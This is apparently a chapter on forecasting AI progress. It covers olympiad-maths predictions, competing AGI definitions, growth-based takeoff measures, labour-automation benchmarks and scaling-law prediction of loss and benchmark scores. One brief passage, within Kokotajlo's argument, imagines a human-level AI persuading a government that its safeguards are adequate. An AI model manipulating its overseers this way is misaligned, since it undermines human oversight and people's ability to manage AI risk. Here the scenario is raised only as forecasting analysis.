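Forecasts about mathematics are easier to score. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high school competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The combined forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for 2025, and Steinhardt found even the 2025 figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years sooner than forecast.

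The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. In late 2021 and early 2022, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave probabilities that an AI would reach the gold medal standard by the 2025 contest. They had been arguing about how abruptly AI would advance and wanted a near-term event on which their predictions differed. Superforecasters and AI experts answered a similar question in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

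In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold, according to the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions. An OpenAI model got the same score.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| AI experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
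| Yudkowsky | at least 16% | at most 0.71 |

All the forecasters did worse than the Brier score of 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have earned. A single event doesn't establish who is the better forecaster, but the ratios between the probabilities are informative. Yudkowsky gave gold at least twice the probability that Christiano did. The result of their famous bet should therefore have shifted someone who thought their two views of AI progress equally likely only modestly, to about two to one in favour of Yudkowsky's.

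The exact wording mattered here too. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads, normally the sixth. That did not happen in 2025, when the Google and OpenAI systems each solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Before anyone saw the 2025 problems, both events might have seemed fair tests of whether AI would be superb at olympiad mathematics.

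Earlier in 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over the rule that developers must have built the AI before the contest. One trader wanted Christiano and Yudkowsky to call the bet settled, "at least in spirit", if a new model scored gold on the 2024 problems. Another replied that the market should still resolve "no" if every model then failed in 2025. The July results made the argument moot. On another question, which required a *publicly available* language model, the median Metaculus forecast was July 2026.

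### What the medal implied

A forecaster can also be right about when an event will happen and wrong about what it will mean. Suppose two people both give olympiad gold an 8% chance. One thinks an AI able to win it would be replacing office workers within a year, and the other thinks it would be a good contest mathematician and not much else. The July 2025 result gives them identical Brier scores. To tell them apart, someone would also have had to ask each of them for the probability of office automation *given* a gold medal.

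Later events suggest that people could get this second forecast wrong in both directions. By September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger had graded five well-known predictions, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The misses included predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The 20% success rate means little, because the site's editors graded the predictions themselves and had chosen five of the most publicized ones. Still, anyone who expected the medal and those broader changes to happen together would have been wrong.

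In research mathematics, the mistake was to expect too little of AI. Six months after the olympiad result, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. By August, according to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems and the prediction looked wrong, although scoring it was more ambiguous than expected. The following month, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then formalised and verified the proof. The gold medal was therefore a fairly good sign of what was coming in mathematics, but a poor guide to when offices would change.

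The Metaculus lists carry the same risk. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the harder question won't be general enough to count as AGI. The market is tiny and its creator decides the answer, but these traders evidently thought that forecasters could predict the question's resolution date exactly and still be wrong about when AGI arrives.

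### Definitions that try to be checkable

Part of the trouble is that people use the term AGI to mean different things. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser describes how its meaning has changed since the time when it appeared only in technical papers. Several researchers have tried to define the term without reducing it to four tests.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A program can be superhuman at chess and still count as narrow. To be a competent AGI, a system has to reach the median across most cognitive tasks. This avoids a single yes-or-no threshold and lets someone describe a model as expert at programming but below competent at something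 else. But the paper left the list of tasks for later work, and without that list two people with the same data could disagree about a system's level.

Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on MATH, MMLU and APPS, published a more exact definition of AGI with colleagues in 2025. They define it as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a psychological theory of human intelligence, they divide cognition into ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each weighted 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%.

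Forecasters can't reliably draw a line from 27% through GPT-5's 57% to AGI at 100%. The equal weights are a choice, and different weights would change the slope. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a model with the same zero but full marks everywhere else would get 90% while being unable to learn a new job the way a person does. The ten separate scores are therefore more useful than the total, because they show which ability is missing.

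Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", which he defines as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He puts the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects "full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. To test for minimal AGI, Legg suggests giving the system a large set of tests, then having people spend months looking for an ordinary cognitive task it fails. As in the Turing test, people try to expose the machine's failings, but it doesn't have to pretend to be human, and the result depends on how hard they look.

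Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis means something closer to full AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis expects it within two to three years and has proposed an "Einstein Test", which asks whether an AI that knows only the physics of 1911 could come up with general relativity. The test is clearly demanding, but running it would require training a powerful model on nothing written after 1911, which may never be worth the cost. A system could also automate most office work without passing. The two co-founders give similar dates for very different definitions of AGI, so a reader who saw only "AGI within three years" would think they agreed more than they do.

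### When a loose term is the better target

The philosopher Toby Ord defends forecasting a loosely defined event, "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. He concedes that the term is vague, but he wants to know how long people have left to influence AI, for example by making it safe or pausing its development. One checkable substitute is the year in which AI could replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs. Ord objects that a forecaster would then also have to forecast how that year relates to the deadline for influencing AI. He adds that the substitute draws attention to details that don't affect this deadline, because the date depends heavily on the last 1% of remote jobs, which may always go to humans for legal or personal reasons.

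Ord is right about the last 1%, and the same problem arises with the hardest occupation in the expert survey and the Atari game in the Metaculus question. His point about the additional forecast is weaker. Someone who forecasts "transformative AI" directly still has to judge how particular abilities would lead to it, but does so privately, so nobody else can find mistakes in that judgment. Two people who both answer "2032" may also be imagining different outcomes.

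Zach Stein-Perlman, who has worked on AI forecasting, argues for forecasting specific events instead. He thinks that terms such as AGI and transformative AI are either vague or miss what people care about. High-level machine intelligence, the target of the expert survey, is clearer, but he expects it to come after the developments that matter most. He wants a target that is useful to know about, easy to forecast, preferably concrete, and dependent only on the AI. He also considers a target much like Ord's, the point at which people lose the ability to reduce the risk from AI. But they may lose it gradually, with no single date, and forecasting that loss means forecasting narrower events anyway. He admits that he has no neat solution, but suggests that knowing which abilities will come first, and how far apart they will come, may help more than having one date for the last of them.

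His approach needs many good questions, and each one can take hours to write. The AI Forecasting Dictionary was meant to reduce that work by providing shared definitions. For instance, it defines a job as "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median employee with up to six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the cost. The expert survey, by contrast, required machines to be cheaper than people. Forecasters can cite a numbered version of the Dictionary, so that later corrections don't change what they predicted. Its creators also wanted to collect examples of wording that could produce unintended answers. If someone asks whether a government will nationalise an AI laboratory, for example, the rescue of a carmaker that does research on self-driving cars could count as a "yes". Shared definitions catch such problems, but they can't ensure that forecasters are asking about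 the right thing.

A cluster of questions answers Ord better. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Metaculus requires success on every test on its list, so one awkward requirement can delay the resolution of the whole question. If AI had an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each of ten tasks by some date, it would have a 35% chance of succeeding at all ten and a 93% chance of succeeding at eight or more. Real tasks aren't independent, which narrows the gap, but the looser rule is still much less sensitive to an odd requirement like Montezuma's Revenge. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests splitting AGI into abilities such as continual learning and hierarchical planning and asking for a forecast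 of each. Someone who predicts AGI in three years would then have to say when AI will gain each missing ability.

Ord says that a precise event leaves the forecaster with a further forecast to make, and a cluster can include that forecast too. Metaculus already has questions about what the world will look like five years after AGI. One is about the share of the US population that will have a job, which is about 60% today. The median answer is 39.7%, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%. Only 28 people have answered it, compared with about 1,900 who have forecast the date of general AI.

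## Transformative AI defined by economic growth

"Transformative AI", the target that Ord defends, began as a funder's term. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was deciding how much to spend on AI and wanted to know how deeply it might change people's lives. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) called AI transformative if it brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines transformative AI by its effects, so a system that greatly sped up a few branches of science could qualify even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities.

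Karnofsky thought this left too much to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways:

- AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI could do tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself.

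The wages test is the easiest to check and much less demanding than full automation of labor, but it again defines AI by what it can do. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. A machine that could do half the world's paid work would pass the wages test even if governments banned it and it transformed nothing.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that most readers also underestimated the change he had in mind. People who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. In Muehlhauser's charts of six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment through recorded history, the change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly notes that the business changes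 people were already calling transformative fell far short of that standard.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, replaced the historical comparison with a number. She defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, at about 30% a year instead of about 3%, assuming that people use it wherever that would be profitable. Because of this assumption, nobody can simply look up whether transformative AI has arrived. If companies were slow to adopt the software, economists would have to estimate the growth it would have caused.

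### Slow takeoff as a sequence of doublings

Paul Christiano used growth to define the speed of AI "takeoff", the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and fast if it lasted minutes to days, but it was unclear what would mark its start and end. Under Christiano's definition, which AI Impacts reproduces, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

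If output doubles in n years at a steady rate, the annual growth rate is 2^(1/n) − 1. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of 18.9%, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

| Growth | Annual rate | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| World economy in recent decades | about 3% | 23 years |
| Threshold in the Karger paper's question for 2045 | 15% | 5 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 18.9% | 4 years |
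| Cotra's transformative AI, if widely used | about 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

The growth doesn't have to be steady. Rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in successive years also double output. But if the rates were 3%, 3%, 10%, 30% and then 100%, output would have risen by only 52% in the four years before the year in which it doubled. That would be a fast takeoff, even though annual growth had already reached 30%.

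Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a cruder version of a powerful AI should be easier to build and almost as useful, so it would transform the economy first. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This seems to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, at some point between 10,000 and 4000 BC. This history supports Christiano's view, although estimates of output in those periods are very rough.

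In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano worked through a simple case in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Four years earlier AI output was almost nothing, so the total has nearly doubled since then, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest. This completes a four-year doubling just in time for takeoff to count as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced half as much as people. The total would have grown by only about 50% in the previous four years, or about two-thirds with ordinary growth included, so takeoff would count as fast. AI improves smoothly in both cases, so a fast takeoff in this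 sense doesn't require a sudden jump.

It is also unclear how to apply the definition if output never doubles in a year. That could happen because AI turns out to be less useful than expected, or because it causes a catastrophe first.

### Growth may come too late

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that growth is a poor guide to the date that matters most, the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different AI abilities and follow after different delays. Kokotajlo compares predicting AI from past growth to predicting fossil fuel use from past temperatures.

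In one of his scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is far too expensive to replace many workers, but a single copy might be clever enough to persuade a government that its safeguards were adequate. Building factories and competing with established companies could take years longer. In other scenarios, rival powers keep their best AI off the market, or AI persuasion makes it much harder for people to agree on how to handle the risk.

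He also points to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would already have been hard for other societies to reverse this. World output was still roughly on its old trend and didn't grow much faster until around 1850. The analogy makes this order of events plausible, but it doesn't show how likely it is with AI, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily.

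There are good reasons to keep economic output as the measure. It is concrete, and governments and companies already care about economic value. Open Philanthropy, a funder, had compared US policy changes by whether they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Output also has a true zero, so saying that it doubled has a clear meaning, unlike saying that a benchmark score doubled. Christiano also argues that growth is a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages.

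In comments on the LessWrong version of the essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano's reason was that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could use a new system before a substantially better one existed. Another commenter cites economists' findings that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers required costly reorganisation, and that a technology of this kind can even lower output at first. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether companies can adopt AI much faster than they adopted these earlier technologies.

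Kokotajlo's argument shows that ordinary growth figures are weak evidence that there is plenty of time left, though he acknowledges that it doesn't establish that the point of no return will come first. His own definition of slow takeoff uses five conditions, such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether many projects share the lead. He admits that this definition lacks precise resolution criteria, but he would rather refine a definition of the right thing than measure the wrong thing precisely. He thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a better proxy than world output, and other forecasters have since used AI companies' revenue.

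### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, tests whether a model can do work that people pay for, a question that falls between test scores and economic growth. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One task is to make a stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone and monitor. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

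The best model in the original study scored 47.6%. Less than a year later, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. A newer leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, uses the same dataset but compares models with each other, so its ratings don't measure how often a model would beat a professional. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual version of this scale, Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

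*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gives a very different picture. It uses 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the original and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

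The best system had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. Import AI (2026) reported a rate of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the same model at 15.8%. Some of the increase probably comes from a better setup, which gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Fable 5.2, so the best system's rate may already be higher than 15.8%.

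GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. Someone who saw only one of these results might expect mass automation of office work within months or very little automation, depending on which result it was.

Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search, so its results suggest that AI can help workers but don't show that it can complete whole projects. Project length doesn't seem to explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because success did not fall as human working time rose. The type of work probably matters more. When a client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking one with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed.

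The 15.8% figure also doesn't mean that AI can do that share of all remote work, because the final set of projects covers only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to people, which are probably hard for AI, but also back-end programming, which may be easier.

The choice of judge can affect a score as much as the choice of projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human judges, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. A forecaster could use its rankings to pick the better of two models, but its scores would lead them to badly overestimate how much work the models can do.

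Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure closer to economic value, "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects. Suppose two projects cost $100 and $900, and AI can complete only the cheaper one, for $10. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%.

### From lines of code to released software

Even when AI does a task well, other steps can limit the final output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, which reduces the risk that the comparison group was using the same tools undetected. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents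 that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Someone could truthfully report that AI increased programmers' output by 1,630%, 180% or 30%, depending on which row they cite. The 180% figure is for commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, and the 30% figure is for software that developers released.

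Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with "weak links". AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review the changes and prepare the release. The study estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with equal weights, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

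where A is the code coming from the earlier stage, H is human effort at the next one, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A unlimited raises it by only 26%, so almost all the benefit comes from the first doubling. A much better coding model would then add little to output unless it also took over some of the reviewing, or people found ways to do less of it.

The gains shrink further by the time software reaches users. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data are consistent with both explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit could be. Developers chose when to adopt the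 tools, so some may have adopted them just as a busy period was starting. The researchers matched developers on earlier activity to limit this problem.

### What growth can reveal about capability

If world output doubled in four years, this would be very strong evidence of capable AI, since it is hard to think of anything else that could cause such growth soon. Unlike a test score, it would also show that AI was cheap enough to use widely and that people had removed the worst bottlenecks.

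The lack of such growth is much harder to interpret. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in US jobs, although mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Someone looking only at the economy would therefore miss almost everything robots can do. Even after prices fall, preferences and regulation could delay their use.

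We can't infer the size of a capability gain from the size of its economic effect either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the greatest footballers are only slightly better than typical professionals on abilities that are easy to measure, but earn vastly more and win far more championships. Work for clients can be similar, since a design that is almost good enough earns nothing until a small improvement turns it into a finished product. The automation rate could therefore jump without a comparable jump in the underlying ability.

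Output statistics can also hide very large improvements. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can produce and half on things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, a basket of goods that used to cost $100 costs $55, and the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same income buys 2.0 times as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI can produce for a dollar therefore changes measured output by about 10%. Services that AI provides for free may not appear in the figures, and measured output can fall if people stop paying someone else for them.

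## Training loss and what models can do

World output responds to AI late, after companies have adopted it and people have cleared the bottlenecks around it. Developers measure training loss much earlier, while a model is still learning, and they can forecast it more accurately than almost anything else about a new model. But training loss is much harder to connect to what people mean by capability.

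In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p was 0.5, 2.30 if p was 0.1, and zero only if p was 1. Developers average the loss over a huge number of tokens. An average of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

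### A formula for the loss

To find out how loss depends on the size of a model and the amount of text, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the data. α and β determine how quickly the two kinds of extra loss shrink as N and D grow.

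In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The table applies their constants to Gopher, Chinchilla and a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from training | Predicted loss |
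|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, is roughly 6 × N × D, so Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of compute to train. Chinchilla has the lower predicted loss because Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The difference in loss is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 13.9%, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. The imaginary model would take 100 times as much compute as Chinchilla and cut the loss by another 0.088, but we can't work out from the formula how many exam points that would add.

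Even the formula took several attempts to get right. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted power laws to loss and recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one training schedule for all its models, which made short training runs perform worse than they could have.

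The constants that Hoffmann's team published for the loss curve later turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found that they implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the paper's two other methods supported 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding made the errors worse. The stated confidence intervals were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. Loss did follow a smooth curve, but a forecaster who extrapolated it with the published constants would have been much too confident.

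### Forecasts made before the end of training

The best-known forecast of loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which wasn't in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction by fitting a curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and it was very accurate.

OpenAI also forecast something closer to capability, the share of GPT-4's attempts that would pass on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. It extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest problems.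 The method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because otherwise there is no trend to extend.

More recently, an open project registered a prediction of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model before training it. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes a smaller model in the same series, the prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run. For a loss of about 2, that is an error of at most about 0.004, much smaller than the 0.026 gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

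### Why some scores seemed to jump

While loss fell smoothly, scores on some tasks stayed flat and then rose steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then did far better than chance. LaMDA, another model family, needed about five times as much compute before its scores rose.

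In one of their cases, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and roughly eight times as much compute. The developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from GPT-3's flat scores, even though they had seen all the data available at the time.

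Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the pass rate is p²⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Pass rate for the whole answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
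|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004% | 8 |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the pass rate from about 1% to 36%. On a test with 100 questions, the first three models in the table would probably score zero or one, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. The values in the last column, for the same models, fall steadily.

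Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic performance depended on how it was measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but wrote many more questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. The researchers also created jumps by choosing harsh scoring rules for image models that nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities.

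### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

The table assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. A model that carries digits incorrectly will probably get several digits wrong together. The calculation also assumes that accuracy per token rises smoothly, without explaining why it rises on a particular task at a particular scale.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2022. They agreed that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, and found that loss improved on six of the emergent tasks while the scores were still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right. Schaeffer's second scoring rule accounts for some of these jumps, since a small change in probabilities can change which option the model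 rates most likely.

But some bends remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a Chinese exam, C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which is also used to rate forecasters' probabilities. All three stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, also concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in smooth measures, in the loss on single examples, and in models' internal representations. They don't yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

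A jump that comes entirely from the scoring can still matter to users. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a tool that writes correct programs 36% of the time is useful in a way that one at 1% is not. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether such an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. The main question for forecasting is whether anyone could have predicted the jump. A forecaster with the finer measure could have, but not very precisely. If they had expected an accuracy per token of 0.93 when the true figure was 0.95, they would have predicted a pass rate of 23% instead of 36%.

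Multiple-choice tests add a further difficulty because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.40, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The model now predicts the right answer better, but its mark on the question falls from one to zero. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the main reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. A forecast must also predict the probability of each wrong option, and pretraining loss gives little information about those probabilities.

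### From compute to a benchmark score

The usual response is to predict the score in two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give a clear example. They first predicted a model's "task loss", which is its loss on the text of the correct answers to one benchmark, using a formula of the same form as Hoffmann's. They then converted task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

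Accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the task loss, and a, b, k and L₀ are fitted separately for each benchmark. The curve is flat near the score for guessing, rises through the middle and flattens again near 100%. A smooth fall in loss can therefore produce a rapid rise in accuracy.

The researchers fitted both steps to 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of two much larger ones. Training the small models took only 1% as much compute as training the large ones. On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the predictions were within 2 points for both models. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. The worst prediction, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, was off by about 17% of the true score.

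On the benchmarks with large errors, the small models' results also fluctuated more between the last few checkpoints of training, so a forecaster could have known in advance which predictions to trust less. It was harder to know how to fix those predictions. Replacing task loss with loss on ordinary web text cut the ARC-Challenge error for the smaller target model from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised the MMLU error for the larger one from 0.7% to 5%.

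Models with fewer than several billion parameters can't reliably choose an answer by its letter, so Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer instead. Most people who quote an MMLU score are thinking of the letter format.

Evidence is mixed on whether the intermediate step is necessary. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors compound across the two steps. It uses a direct formula, −ln(Q) = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing) and C is training compute. The formula's average error was 2 points across 12 benchmarks, although it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

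These results conflict less than they seem. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the performance of models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted, and kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. The target models in the earlier study had about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest of the small models, and much higher ratios. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. This is statistically sensible, but it means the method can't predict when an ability will first appear.

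### How often prediction works

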